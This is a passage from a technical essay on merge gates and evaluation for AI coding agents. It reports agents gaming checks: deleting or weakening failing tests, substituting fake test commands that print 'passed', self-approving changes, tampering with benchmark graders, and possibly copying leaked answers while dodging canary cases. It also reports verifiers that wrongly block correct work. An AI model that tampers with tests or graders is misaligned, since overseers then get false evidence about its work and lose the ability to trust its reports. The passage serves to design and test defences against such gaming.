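A second classifier can flag a change for human review even when the risk level doesn't require it. Since both classifiers read the change, an author might make a risky change look routine. Rules based on file paths are harder to get around. paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, notes that billing code and pipeline files always need human approval, and that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. The payment patch would therefore need human approval regardless of the classifiers' output.

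Approved changes enter a merge queue, which runs the checks again on the latest shared version with each change added. This catches changes that pass separately but fail together. Anthropic employees usually use new features first, and the team can quickly switch off or reverse a change that causes problems.

Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team later reverted fell by more than 40%. As a hypothetical example, a team that went from reverting 50 of 1,000 changes to 60 of 2,000 would see its share of reverts fall from 5% to 3%, even though the number of reverts rose.

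These results suggest that the team greatly increased its output without losing control of quality, but they don't show how much the review process contributed. Claude may have become better at writing code over those months, or the team may have merged more small, low-risk changes. Reverts also reflect only the problems that somebody noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change.

All the AI reviewers in the account are versions of Claude, so they may share blind spots with the code's author. paddo, a developer who has other companies' models review changes after Claude, reports that 29 of 51 such reviews found serious bugs, though 12 of those 29 came from one large pull request.

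The team also had to stop its agents from reviewing endlessly. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair overnight, according to @IT. About 59% of the lines the reviewer kept flagging had been there since the first review, so it was finding old problems a few at a time. The team changed its rules for repeat reviews, and the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. The average number of reviews before a pass fell from 2.08 to 1.32.

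The team separately tests every change to the reviewer's prompt, tools or model on a collection of pull requests that had caused incidents or needed reverting. Engineers who knew the code confirmed where each bug was, so people set the correct answers even though Claude does most of the daily reviewing.

The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author. It monitors reverts and incidents, but does not automatically require more human approvals when they rise. Its engineers want that safeguard in place before they let more changes merge without a person.

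### What separation costs

The most obvious drawback of requiring human approval is delay. Before Cloudflare introduced AI reviewers, the median wait for a first review was often hours. Waiting for a human before running workflows on an agent's changes also slows the agent down, because it can't check whether its tests pass. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting that lets administrators remove that wait if they accept the security risk. A better compromise for many teams would be to run ordinary tests immediately in an environment without passwords or network access, and require human approval only for workflows that need either.

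Legitimate test changes also become slower, because they need the test owner's approval. A team can limit the burden by letting agents add ordinary tests freely and requiring approval only to change or delete existing ones. Test settings and files that the test runner loads automatically would still need an owner's approval.

Independent verifiers also block correct work. In Sion and April's main study, the tests from the more thorough same-model verifier would have blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs, and would still have blocked eight after the bug in the test software was fixed. Somebody has to settle these disputes, and if the test owner is busy, people will look for ways around the rule.

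A developer working alone can't satisfy a two-person rule, but can still use an AI reviewer in a fresh context, protect the tests from the agent, and require a deliberate human decision for risky changes. These measures limit what the agent can do, but they don't provide a second person's judgment.

Even in a large company, one administrator may be able to switch off every rule. Anyone who can merge a policy file can start using Claude Approvals in a repository, and an owner of the organisation's Claude account can turn it off everywhere. GitHub administrators can also change branch rules. Companies need someone with this power, because otherwise a faulty gate could block an urgent fix.

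Agents should never have administrator credentials, and people shouldn't use an administrator account for everyday coding. Clark and Wilson's rule suggests that whoever changes the gate's policy shouldn't also use the new policy to merge their own change. If the platform can't enforce this, it can at least send a record of each rule change to a second person and to a log that the administrator can't edit. An administrator could then still bypass the gate in an emergency, but someone else would find out.

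## Testing the gate with submissions it must reject

Jarmak built a queue to hold actions that an agent wasn't allowed to take without human approval. An audit found that some scripts let the action go ahead when a component was missing. In another of Jarmak's systems, a check was supposed to prevent agents from editing code until they had reproduced the bug, but it blocked nothing when a program it relied on wasn't installed. Testing with only good, properly approved work wouldn't have exposed either fault.

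If a gate has merged 500 good patches and never received a bad one, its record is evidence of how often good patches pass, but a script that approves everything would have the same record. The value of a pass also depends on how often bad patches pass, and a team can't estimate that without submitting patches it knows are bad. Ordinary traffic includes some bad patches, but nobody knows how many got through. Most of them are also honest mistakes, so they may never have tested a control against reused approvals.

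Checking one judge against another doesn't solve this. Jarmak points out that two graders that pass everything agree 100% of the time.

### A suite of negative tests

A *negative test* is a submission the team knows is unacceptable and sends through the gate to check that the gate rejects it. The suite below uses the payment and reviewer examples. Each entry lists what the gate should do and which control it tests.

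| Submission | Expected result | Control it exercises |
|---|---|---|
| An empty change | Rejected, because the test for double charges still fails | The requirement that a change does something |
| A known-bad patch, such as the ten-minute rule | Rejected, because two coffees produce one charge | Held-out tests and the AI reviewer |
| A mutant that ties the payment key to the login session | Rejected, because a resend after a new login charges twice | The strength of the tests |
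| A faulty patch that also deletes or weakens the test for its fault | Blocked until the test owner approves the test change | Protection of the tests |
| A faulty patch with a fake test command that only prints "passed" | Rejected, because no tests ran | The check that the tests ran |
| A changed scoring setting that turns a missing rating into a 3 | Blocked until the owner of the scoring code approves | Protection of the scoring |
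| A candidate given the marked answer to an impossible case | Blocked, with a leak alarm | Leak detection |
| A correct patch that only its author has approved | Blocked for lack of a valid approval | Separate accounts |
| An approved patch with one later edit | Blocked until someone approves the new version | Approval of an exact version |

A rejection shows that a control works only if that control caused it. If the self-approved patch also fails a test, the gate will reject it even when the approval rule is broken. Each entry should start from a submission that would pass and change only what the control is meant to catch. The team can confirm this by switching off that control in a test copy of the gate and resubmitting. If the gate still rejects the submission, something else is also blocking it.

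Jarmak's audit procedure also removes each program or service the gate depends on, one at a time, and checks that a rejected action can't run by any other route. These tests have to run in a contained environment, because a bad patch that gets past the real gate ends up in the product. A copy of the repository works if it has the same rules, accounts and permissions as the original.

### Positive controls

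A gate that rejects everything would get a perfect score on this suite, so the suite also needs honest submissions that the gate should accept. The most useful ones closely resemble the bad ones. Examples are a deleted test whose owner agreed to the deletion, an edited patch with a new approval rather than a reused one, and a correct payment patch written differently from the one the team has on file.

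*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes a verification company's tests of its own tool. The company ran 2,940 evaluations covering four families of faults and reported how well the tool detected each family. It also gave the tool 60 clean items, and the tool flagged none of them. The study didn't involve AI agents, but a gate also needs to be measured on how well it detects faults and how often it flags clean work.

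An independent reviewer tested the finished grader of *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long chains of calls to online services, by looking for correct solutions it would reject and wrong answers it would accept. Six attacks succeeded. Only one reviewer tried this, in a single pass, so other attacks may also work.

### Submissions that do no work

The easiest negative test uses a *null agent*, which does nothing useful. Jarmak wrote one that repeated each task's instructions back as its answer and ran it on every gradable task in a benchmark. Some graders gave it credit. One grader searched for words that were already in the instructions, so it gave the null agent full marks.

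Other audits found similar faults:

- *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stopped immediately scored 38% on the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service, and 6% on the retail tasks. Some customers ask for refunds they aren't entitled to, so the right outcome is an unchanged database.
- In a case from *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), an agent read a chapter it was supposed to summarise and then stopped. The benchmark's own validity check marked the empty submission as invalid, but the scoring code gave it a perfect score.
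- In pilot runs for *OmniStepBench* (2026), an AI judge gave points to empty outputs. Fixed rules now send suspicious scores to a judge from a different model family, which sets the score to zero if the evidence doesn't support it.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) turns this into a rule for choosing a metric. If $f$ is the metric, $a_\varnothing$ the null agent and $a_{\text{ref}}$ a real one, the metric is acceptable as a main result only if

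$$f(a_\varnothing)+\varepsilon\le f(a_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \varepsilon>0$$

The real agent has to outscore a submission that must be rejected by some margin, and a metric that fails this test should not be optimized. Two metrics failed it in a project where an agent moved code from one database system to another. An empty migration scored higher than the agent on every main metric published up to then. One metric compared the outputs of the old and new code and treated two empty outputs as a perfect match. The old code produced no output for 11 of the first 20 pieces, so an empty migration would score at least 55% on those 20.

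The same check would probably have caught the placeholder prompt that won in Wahi's code-quality suite, because a reviewer that gave every repository a 3 would probably have beaten the real reviewer before any search began.

In the reviewer example, the team needs two null reviewers. One approves every stored change, so it raises no false alarms and would win if the team measured only false alarms. The other flags every change, so it finds every defect. Each is right on half of the 200 changes, so a new prompt has to do clearly better than 50%.

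### Assay's twelve scenarios

In *Assay*, Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026) describe a merge gate that they tested with scripted good and bad behaviour. Assay records each claim about the code, such as "the tests pass", together with the command that ran, its exit code and the number of tests. It ties the claim to a fingerprint of the code and everything that code depends on, so the claim expires when any of it changes. The gate then applies fixed rules without using a model.

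The test project was a small Python program with a real test suite. One script played the author and another the reviewer. Three of the 12 scenarios were honest, and all three passed:

- a small edit with tests and an independent approval
- an edit to a central part of the program, with extra checks and human approval
- a dispute that went three rounds, which the gate blocked until a human settled it

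The other nine were adversarial, and the gate blocked each one through the control designed for it.

| Scripted behaviour | What blocked it |
|---|---|
| No evidence at all | Missing evidence |
| Tests of the edited code but not of the code that depends on it | Missing evidence |
| Tests that ran before the edit | Expired evidence |
| Author approves its own claim | No independent approval |
| Forged claim and approval | Invalid signature |
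| Broken code with a real test run | The test command reported failure |
| Broken code with a fake test command | The command wasn't a plausible test run |
| Broken code with the failing test deleted | Fewer tests ran than before |
| Reviewer rejects the claim | The review |

In the deleted-test scenario, the author breaks the code and substitutes a placeholder for the test that would have caught the fault. The real test command then passes, and the reviewer approves without looking. The gate still blocks the change because fewer tests ran than were recorded in the earlier accepted evidence and no human had approved the reduction.

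Counting tests is a simple control, but an author could get around it by adding placeholders to keep the total the same. Weak tests are also common when no one is trying to cheat. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) found that 18% to 67% of new agent-written test files, depending on the agent, had strong checks of the program's output. Tiwari and colleagues plan to track each test individually, which would catch the placeholders but not a test that keeps its name and checks less. A negative-test suite therefore needs a submission that weakens a test as well as one that deletes a test.

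Tiwari and colleagues also acknowledge that the same people designed the checks and wrote the attacks, so they recommend independent testing. The scenarios show that each control works in at least one case, but they are poor evidence of how the controls would handle attacks the designers didn't think of.

### Mutants as a check on the judge

A *mutant* is a copy of correct code with one small edit that makes it wrong. The share of mutants that a gate rejects estimates how well its tests and reviewers find faults of that kind. If the old tests caught a mutant and the new ones don't, the suite has become worse at detecting that fault, even if the number of tests is the same.

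The choice of mutants affects what the result means. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites research in which mutants related to a recent change correlated more strongly with real bugs than mutants spread evenly through the program. Mutants of this kind suit a merge gate, which mostly has to find faults in new changes. In the payment example, the useful mutants are in the code that recognises repeats.

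Many simple mutants fail the visible tests, so they don't test the rest of the judge. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) describes a way to make mutants that are harder to catch. A model receives a programming problem, a correct solution and the visible tests, and has to write a version that passes all of those tests but fails at least one hidden test. The study uses 542 short Python problems whose hidden test suites are much larger than the visible ones.

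Such a mutant passes the visible tests by design, so the gate can reject it only through its held-out tests or a reviewer. The mutant must also fail the hidden test, which confirms that the edit changed the program's behaviour. Without that condition, some mutants would be harmless rewrites that a good gate should accept.

The same method works for an AI reviewer. The team can plant mutants in realistic pull requests and count how many the reviewer finds with the old prompt and with the new one. The team should also include the unmodified pull requests, because a reviewer that flags every change would find every mutant.

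### SplitBench's admission tests

When Houlamy and colleagues converted existing tasks to SplitBench, which judges results outside the environment where the submitted code runs, each conversion had to handle four kinds of submission correctly:

| Submission | Required result |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own solution | Passes both the original grader and SplitBench |
| Unchanged code | Fails both |
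| Mutants, here meaning plausible wrong solutions | Get the same verdict from both |
| Attempts to tamper with the grading | Fail SplitBench |

The rule for mutants differs from the one for an ordinary gate because the converted checks were meant to copy the original task's standard, including its weaknesses. If the original tests miss a mutant, the converted checks should miss it too. The mutants targeted the places where the converted checks differed most from the originals, such as a numerical tolerance.

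Across the 180 conversions, agents wrote 429 tampering attacks. The original graders accepted 230 of them (54%), and SplitBench accepted none. One accepted attack deleted a vulnerable file instead of fixing it. Another type added a test file that printed a pass for every expected test.

The original graders' 230 acceptances are more informative than SplitBench's zero acceptances. A conversion was admitted only after every attack on it had failed, so the zero was guaranteed for every conversion in the study. The agent that wrote each conversion also wrote the attacks on it. Nobody had adjusted the original graders in response to these attacks, so the 230 acceptances are evidence that those graders were easy to fool.

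Attackers given more freedom did much better against SplitBench. Of Claude Opus 5.5's later attempts, 307 finished, and 64 of those passed without solving the task. Houlamy and colleagues also ran a smaller trial of 360 attempts against the original graders. The model's safeguards interfered with 264 of them, but 96 finished, and 71 of those passed the original graders without solving the task. SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71.

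A team needs both kinds of test. Fixed attacks are easy to repeat and show when a known control has stopped working, while an agent told to get a bad change through can find a weakness nobody has listed.

### Canary cases

Wahi's 47-case contract suite accidentally included a case that treated a full stop as a fatal violation, and that case exposed the leaked answers. Wahi now recommends deliberately planting one such *canary case* in each suite. It should look like any other case to the system under review. If a candidate passes it, or gets a perfect score on the whole suite, the team investigates a possible leak before promoting anything. The best possible score on the contract suite without leaked answers would then be 46 out of 47, or 97.9%. A canary doesn't depend on how the answer leaked, so it can reveal a route that the team hasn't thought of. ImpossibleBench applies the same idea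 to every task in a benchmark.

A canary's answer has to be nearly impossible to guess. Suppose the team in the reviewer example labels a clean change as defective and uses it as a canary. An honest reviewer that wrongly flags 10% of clean changes would pass this canary 10% of the time, setting off a false alarm. A better canary requires the reviewer to report a specific invented defect, such as a breach of a rule number that doesn't exist.

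The canary also has to stay out of the cases used for tuning. An optimizer would treat it as an error to fix and might teach the reviewer to flag full stops, just as a wrong label led Wahi's optimizer to delete correct tax rules. For the same reason, the canary shouldn't count toward the score used to choose the prompt.

One canary can easily miss a partial leak. If a third of the answers leak at random, a single canary has a one in three chance of being among them. With five canaries, the chance that at least one is among them rises to 87%.

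The main weakness is that a system may recognise the canary. An agent that sees an absurd answer in the key could give an ordinary wrong answer to that case and copy the rest. Wahi acknowledges this possibility and hasn't observed it, but an agent that succeeded wouldn't trigger the canary alarm. Canaries would be harder to recognise if they were more believable, for example if the recorded answer named a plausible defect on the wrong line. The team should also replace the canaries regularly and keep any description of them out of files the agent can read. Even then, the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that nothing leaked.

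To test the canary, the suite includes a candidate that the team has deliberately given the canary's answer. The team checks that the gate blocks this candidate's promotion. If it doesn't, the canary provides no protection.

### What zero failures prove

If a gate misses a fraction $p$ of bad submissions, the probability that it rejects $n$ independent ones in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest miss rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a run is

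$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ trials without a failure, and it is about $3/n$ for large $n$. The same formula applies to honest submissions, where a failure means that the gate rejected good work.

| Trials with no failure | Number | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Assay's honest scenarios | 3 | 63% |
| Assay's adversarial scenarios | 9 | 28% |
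| Clean items in the verification company's test | 60 | 4.9% |
| SplitBench's admission attacks | 429 | 0.7% |

Nine rejections are therefore compatible with a gate that misses more than a quarter of bad submissions. A gate that misses 10% would reject all nine about 39% of the time, while one that misses 55%, like the weakened gate in the earlier made-up example, would do so less than once in a thousand tries. A small suite can therefore reveal a gate that has broken down, but it gives only a rough estimate of the miss rate of one that mostly works. To bring the bound on the miss rate below 1%, a team needs 299 rejections in a row.

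The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the submissions the gate will face. Each of Assay's nine scenarios is a single example of a different behaviour, chosen because the gate had a control for it, so the 28% bound may be too low for other attacks. Running the same nine scripts 50 times wouldn't give 450 independent trials, because a fixed rule returns the same answer each time. SplitBench's 429 attacks cover only 180 tasks. If attacks on the same task tend to succeed or fail together, 180 is a better count of independent trials, and the bound rises to about 1.7%.

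SplitBench's bound has a more serious problem, because its designers admitted a conversion only after every attack had failed. The bound would be justified if 429 fresh attacks of the same kind had all failed. It doesn't apply to other kinds of attack, and 64 of 307 later attempts succeeded, a rate of 21%, or 30 times the bound.

When a team repairs its gate after a failed test, the gate should pass that test from then on. The test can still show whether the flaw has returned, but it no longer helps to estimate the miss rate. For a new estimate, the team needs attacks that played no part in the repair.

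### When to run the suite again

A test result applies only to the version of the gate that the team tested. Jarmak advises replaying release tests after any change to the model, prompt, tools, surrounding software, sandbox or verifier, and, when permissions change, repeating the audit of who can stop an action. The negative tests need rerunning after the same changes, because each change can make the gate fail a different test. A new model may miss mutants that the old one found, an update to the surrounding software may cause an unreadable result to count as a pass, and a new permission may let an author approve their own change.

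The suite should also run at regular intervals, because a provider may update a hosted model or a platform may change a default setting without any action by the team. If an administrator switches off a rule during an emergency, the suite should run again afterward to confirm that the rule is back on.

Entries that test a fixed rule, such as the reused approval, need only one run each time. Entries that depend on an AI reviewer need several, since the reviewer may catch a planted defect in one run and miss it in the next. When a bad change passes the gate in real use, the team can add it to the suite along with its corrected version, which the gate should accept.

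## Turning separated evidence into a decision to promote

A gate that has passed its negative tests still needs a rule for ordinary candidates, whose quality nobody knows in advance. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) sets out such a rule for agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools or memory. The steps below follow it, with the rewritten reviewer prompt as the candidate.

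1. Freeze the candidate. The team records a fingerprint of the new prompt, and any later edit creates a new candidate.
2. Fix the metrics and margins. Before anyone sees a result, the team decides, for example, that false alarms must fall by at least 5 percentage points and that the share of defects found may fall by at most 5.
3. Draw fresh cases. Nobody may have used them to write or choose the prompt, since reuse inflates the score.
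4. Compare the candidate with the current version. Both prompts review the same changes, so neither gets an easier set.
5. Check protected abilities, such as finding defects, against a fixed older version.
6. Apply the mandatory checks, such as output format, permissions and spending limits. A high score can't make up for a failure here.
7. Release the candidate to a small share of use. Engineers call this a canary release, though it has nothing to do with the canary cases that reveal leaks. The team sets the stopping conditions beforehand and names someone who can stop the trial.
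8. Keep a way back. Restoring the old prompt doesn't undo the merges that the new one approved, so the log has to show which version approved each change.

Step 5 uses a fixed older version because small permitted losses add up. If the share of defects found could fall by up to 5 points with each new prompt, four promotions could lower it by 20 points without breaking the rule. When the older version becomes too outdated, Lonkar requires a separate test of its replacement. The total loss permitted since the start is then the sum of the tolerances along the way.

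A candidate can fail because the evidence shows it is worse, or because there isn't enough evidence. The current version stays in both cases, but the log should record the reason, since a candidate that failed for lack of evidence may only need a larger test rather than a better replacement.

### PROCTOR's acceptance rule

Wahi's PROCTOR, which divides the work of improving a prompt among four roles, uses a simpler rule. Let $M(p)=1$ if an edit $p$ passes the mechanical checks, and $T(p)=1$ if the Teacher, the model that grades proposed edits, accepts it. PROCTOR applies the edit to the prompt $S$ only if both equal 1. It then measures the pass rate $R$ again and keeps the edit only if

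$$R(S\oplus p)\ge R(S)$$

where $S\oplus p$ is the edited prompt.

Two of the mechanical checks limit the number of edits and examples. A third searches the new text for instructions to read files or run commands, and the last tries out the edit to confirm that the prompt still parses and specifies the same output. The Teacher can't overrule a mechanical rejection.

The checks that use the fewest tokens run first. In one run on 100 cases, the models that diagnosed, wrote and graded the edit used about 15,000 tokens between them, while running the test suite used about 45 million. If the pass rate falls, the Optimizer gets up to three attempts to repair its edit before PROCTOR restores the previous prompt.

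In about fifty iterations across ten suites, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversions.

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| The edit replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| The agent passed an impossible case | 1 |

The placeholder may not belong in this count, since Wahi also credits a human audit with catching it. All six edits that lowered the pass rate had already passed both the mechanical checks and the Teacher's review, so reading an edit was a poor substitute for measuring its effect.

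The measurement has weaknesses too. It uses the training cases, which include the failures that the edit was meant to fix, and it makes no allowance for chance. Rerunning an unchanged suite can move the result by one case, so PROCTOR can by chance keep an edit that breaks a case or revert a harmless edit. A single pass rate also doesn't show which cases changed, so an edit that fixes two formatting cases and breaks one about tax counts as an improvement.

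The rule also relies on the judge's score, so the edit that filled an agent's explanations with phrases that raise that score would easily satisfy the last condition.

### Subtracting the judge's bias

Lonkar's method, called Evidence-Governed Evolution, tries to correct for a judge that favours the candidate. It needs two independent sets of fresh cases. On the *audit* cases, the everyday judge scores both versions. On the *calibration* cases, the judge and a more trustworthy reference, such as a panel of engineers, each score both versions. The calibration cases show how much the judge exaggerates the candidate's improvement. Each candidate needs its own calibration, because an edit can change the style of the output and so change how lenient the judge is.

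Scores run from 0 to 1. Let $\bar d$ be the average improvement that the judge reports on $n$ audit cases, and $\bar b$ the judge's average exaggeration on $m$ calibration cases. The lower bound on the true improvement is

$$L=\bar d-\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/e)}{n}}-\left(\bar b+\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(1/c)}{m}}\right)$$

where $e$ and $c$ are the chances of error allowed for the two samples. The candidate passes the main test if $L$ is at least the required improvement. For a protected ability, $L$ only has to rule out a loss larger than the permitted one.

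The two square roots come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded measurements is likely to be from its true value. An improvement lies between −1 and 1. The exaggeration is the difference between two improvements, so it lies between −2 and 2, which makes its margin twice as large for the same number of cases.

Lonkar's theorem holds because the true improvement equals the average improvement the judge would measure over unlimited cases, minus the judge's true bias. $L$ can exceed the true improvement only if the audit sample overstates that average by more than its margin, or the calibration sample understates the bias by more than its margin. The chance that either happens is at most $e+c$. For a series of candidates, Lonkar shrinks both error chances in proportion to $1/j^2$ for the $j$th candidate, which keeps the total below a chosen limit,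 such as 5%, however long the series runs.

For one candidate and one metric, with 2,000 cases of each kind and a 2.5% chance of error for each bound, the margins are

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 40}{2000}}\approx 0.061\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{8\ln 40}{2000}}\approx 0.121$$

or about 6 and 12 percentage points. Suppose the judge reports an improvement of 25 points and exaggerates by 3. The best estimate is 22 points, but the lower bound is only $25-6.1-3-12.1=3.8$, so the candidate fails if the team requires 5. Reducing the calibration margin to 6 points would take 8,000 calibration cases, each with reference scores for both versions. Calibrating the judge therefore costs much more than testing the candidate.

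Using audit cases in this way may not be worth doing. The calibration cases already have trustworthy scores for both versions, so the team could compare the versions directly on those 2,000 cases, with a margin of 6.1 points and no audit cases. With Hoeffding margins, this direct comparison always has a smaller margin than the method that uses audit cases, however many the team adds.

The judge becomes useful if the calculation accounts for how rarely it errs. If it gets the comparison wrong in 4% of cases, by one whole pass or fail each time, an ordinary approximate margin would be about 0.9 points instead of 12.1. Lonkar mentions bounds that use this kind of information but doesn't build the method on them.

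Lonkar tested the method only in simulation. Each simulated campaign had ten candidates, each equally likely to be good or harmful, and in the hardest setting the judge exaggerated every improvement by 25 points. Without calibration, the rule accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns. The calibrated rule accepted none. But with 5,000 cases of each kind per candidate and metric, it also rejected about a third of the good candidates, even though each was 25 points better than the current version.

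The calibration cases also have to resemble the audit cases. In another simulation, the judge exaggerated by 25 points but the calibration cases revealed only 5 of them, and the rule accepted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 campaigns.

### Setting the test in advance or watching as results arrive

*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng et al., 2026) proposes a more practical procedure. In the ExecCritic system, one agent writes tests and another repairs code. The procedure governs updates to the software that runs those tests, and each update makes a single change. Before the old or new version runs, a person called the release owner sets the cases, the main metric, the smallest improvement that counts, the cost limit, and the treatment of infrastructure errors. An agent may propose an update, but only the release owner can promote it.

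The quality comparison uses only cases that both versions completed without infrastructure errors, but the error and cost rates count every case. This prevents a common distortion. Suppose a new version crashes on the 20 hardest of 200 cases and does slightly better on the other 180. It would look better on the completed cases, but the update would be rejected because of its 10% crash rate. Tao and colleagues haven't yet run a trial under these rules.

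A test of this kind is valid only if the team waits for all the results. If the team checks after each tenth of the data and stops as soon as the difference looks significant at the 5% level, a candidate no different from the current version will appear different about 19% of the time. "Anytime-valid" methods avoid this by using wider margins that remain valid however often the team checks.

In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) designs a gate around such a method. The gate runs the current and edited agents on the same tasks and calculates a lower bound on the gain. It then subtracts an allowance for how the edit itself may change the conditions under which the agent is judged. Each new edit gets a smaller share of a fixed error budget. The gate accepts an edit if the bound rules out more than a small loss, whereas Lonkar's rule requires a real improvement.

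Sengupta doesn't prove that the combined guarantee holds when the agent proposes its own edits, and leaves this gate out of the live coding runs because it took too long. The gate may also run indefinitely without accepting anything. For a reviewer prompt that changes once a month, a fixed test is simpler. Continuous methods suit the small release, where people will check the results daily.

### When the candidate is itself a judge

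A reviewer that only labels changes as defective or clean is easier to test than most candidates, because the team can check its answers against stored labels without a second judge. Suppose the team collects 100 clean and 100 defective fresh changes and applies the 5-point margins from step 2.

On the clean changes, false alarms fall from 30 to 15, because the new prompt removes 17 and adds two. An ordinary approximate lower bound on the improvement, with a 2.5% chance of error, is about 7 percentage points, which is enough. On the defective changes, the new prompt finds two defects that the old one missed and misses three that the old one found. The net loss is one point, but the data are compatible with a loss of about 5.4, just over the limit, so the old prompt stays. If a fresh test with twice as many defective changes gave the same proportions, the new prompt would be promoted.

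Hoeffding's inequality would make each of these margins 27 points, so even a prompt that removed all 30 false alarms would fail. Guarantees that hold for any possible data are too demanding for test sets of this size.

*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) reports an Airbnb test of a rewritten security-review prompt on 40 pull requests known to have introduced a vulnerability. With GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, the number of vulnerabilities found rose from 21 to 23, which could easily be chance ($p=0.65$). Reliably detecting a true gain of that size would take about 1,500 cases per prompt if each prompt reviewed different cases.

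The new prompt would fail other steps too. GPT-5.5 rewrote it after reading descriptions of vulnerabilities that the old prompt missed, and the test then used the same 40 cases. The study didn't measure false alarms, so a prompt that flagged everything could have scored perfectly. GPT-5.5 also judged the findings, including its own. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri don't treat the gain as confirmed.

Their method of collecting cases is still useful. A confirmed vulnerability should be present just before its fix and absent just after, so a company can draw test cases from its own repair history. The repaired versions could also help measure false alarms, by showing whether the reviewer still reports a vulnerability that has been fixed.

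In *AutoRefine*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) went further and replaced a judge already in use at Meta to review changes from an agent that makes code run faster. They labeled each change by its outcome, so the judge should pass changes that were merged and fail those that people abandoned. The new judge first ran in shadow mode, advising the team that sorts the agent's changes.

| Test changes | Landed changes that pass, old → new judge | Abandoned changes that pass, old → new judge | Ratio of the two pass rates |
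|---|---|---|---|
| Current, 43 changes | 12 of 20 → 18 of 20 | 12 of 23 → 11 of 23 | 1.2 → 1.9 |
| Independent part of these, 17 changes | 6 of 8 → 8 of 8 | 5 of 9 → 4 of 9 | 1.4 → 2.3 |
| Older, 16 changes | 6 of 8 → 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 → 5 of 8 | 3.0 → 1.0 |

The 17 independent current changes are better evidence than the other 26, which were used in selecting the new prompt, but 17 is a small sample. The new judge blocks far fewer good changes but still passes nearly half of the changes that people abandoned. On the older changes, it passes good and abandoned changes equally often, so its verdict there doesn't help tell them apart.

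Whether that should have stopped the promotion depends on what the judge will review. Three workflows produced 12 of the 16 older changes but only 3 of the 17 current ones. A team that still relied on those workflows should have made them a protected ability, or kept the old judge for them.

Merge history is also an imperfect source of labels. People sometimes abandon a change because it is a duplicate, for example. Once they can see the judge's verdicts, they may also abandon changes because the judge rejected them, which makes the old judge look more accurate than it is. Shahidi and colleagues checked for this by looking at the 36 of 43 current changes for which the verdicts were not yet part of the workflow. The new judge's advantage was slightly larger on those.

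### The cost of blocking good work

All these rules reduce the risk of promoting something bad, but they also block good candidates. In Sion and April's study, the same-model verifier's tests would have blocked 14 of 15 correct programs. Fixing a defect that made some tests crash on every program reduced that number to eight, and removing every test that the reference program also failed reduced it to two. Those two were blocked by tests that required the system to accept passwords containing characters it couldn't encode, although the specification didn't settle whether it should.

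Only 0.7% of the verifier's tests were wrong, but requiring every test to pass magnifies small error rates. If a suite has 100 tests and each has an independent 0.7% chance of being wrong, about half of all correct programs will fail at least one. Adding tests makes this worse, so a single failure should lead to an investigation rather than automatic rejection.

From the defect in the test software, Sion and April conclude that such software should refuse evidence it can't run instead of reporting a failure. A gate therefore needs three possible results for each test: passed, failed and couldn't run. A test that couldn't run still has to block promotion, because otherwise code could be promoted when a test crashes. But the problem should go to whoever maintains the gate, not to the code's author.

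Wrong tests can also make the code worse. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, an agent repaired 61.2% of tasks without extra tests. When it revised its patches using tests written by the same base model, its success rate fell to 57.3%. With tests from GPT-5.6, it rose to 65.3%. In Sion and April's study, bad tests didn't make any programs worse, perhaps because the builder could reject a test that contradicted the specification.

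How strict a gate should be depends on the cost of each mistake. Promoting a candidate makes sense when

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{evidence})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{evidence})}>\frac{\text{cost of promoting a bad candidate}}{\text{cost of blocking a good one}}$$

Suppose a bad merge takes 20 hours to find and repair, while wrongly blocking a good change wastes one hour. Merging then makes sense only if the odds that the change is good exceed 20 to 1. A pass from the made-up gate at the start gave odds of 38 to 1, which is enough. When half of the bad candidates the gate would have caught could force a pass, the odds fell to about 7 to 1, so each change would need another check. Promoting a new reviewer requires higher odds, because a bad reviewer affects every later patch.

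### What a person should see

If a person makes the final decision, a message that says only "blocked" isn't much help. Sion and April propose a report that gives the status of each requirement, the evidence for it, and anything the verifier couldn't check. They leave out an overall trust score because there is no tested way to combine such different kinds of evidence into one number. For the payment patch, the report might look like this:

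| Requirement | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A charge resent after one minute costs the customer once | Verified | Held-out tests pass, and they caught every fault planted in this code |
| Two purchases five minutes apart cost the customer twice | Violated | Two coffees produced one charge. The author replies that nobody defined a repeat |
| A charge resent after a new login costs the customer once | Not verified | The test environment has no logins |

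The second row is the most useful because someone at the shop can settle the dispute immediately without reading any code. Some of these questions can come up earlier. When Sion and April's verifiers worked from the specification alone, they raised at least one open question in 91.1% of runs. Sion and April therefore want a person to approve a list of the evidence each requirement needs before anyone writes the code. They haven't tested whether people make better decisions with such reports.

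For a new reviewer prompt, the person also needs the bounds and the number of earlier candidates. If they see only "fifteen points fewer false alarms", they may promote the prompt without knowing that it's still unclear whether it misses more defects.

### Safety and progress

A gate is safe if it never promotes work without the required evidence. It also needs what computer scientists call liveness, meaning that legitimate work eventually gets through, because a gate that rejects everything is safe but useless.

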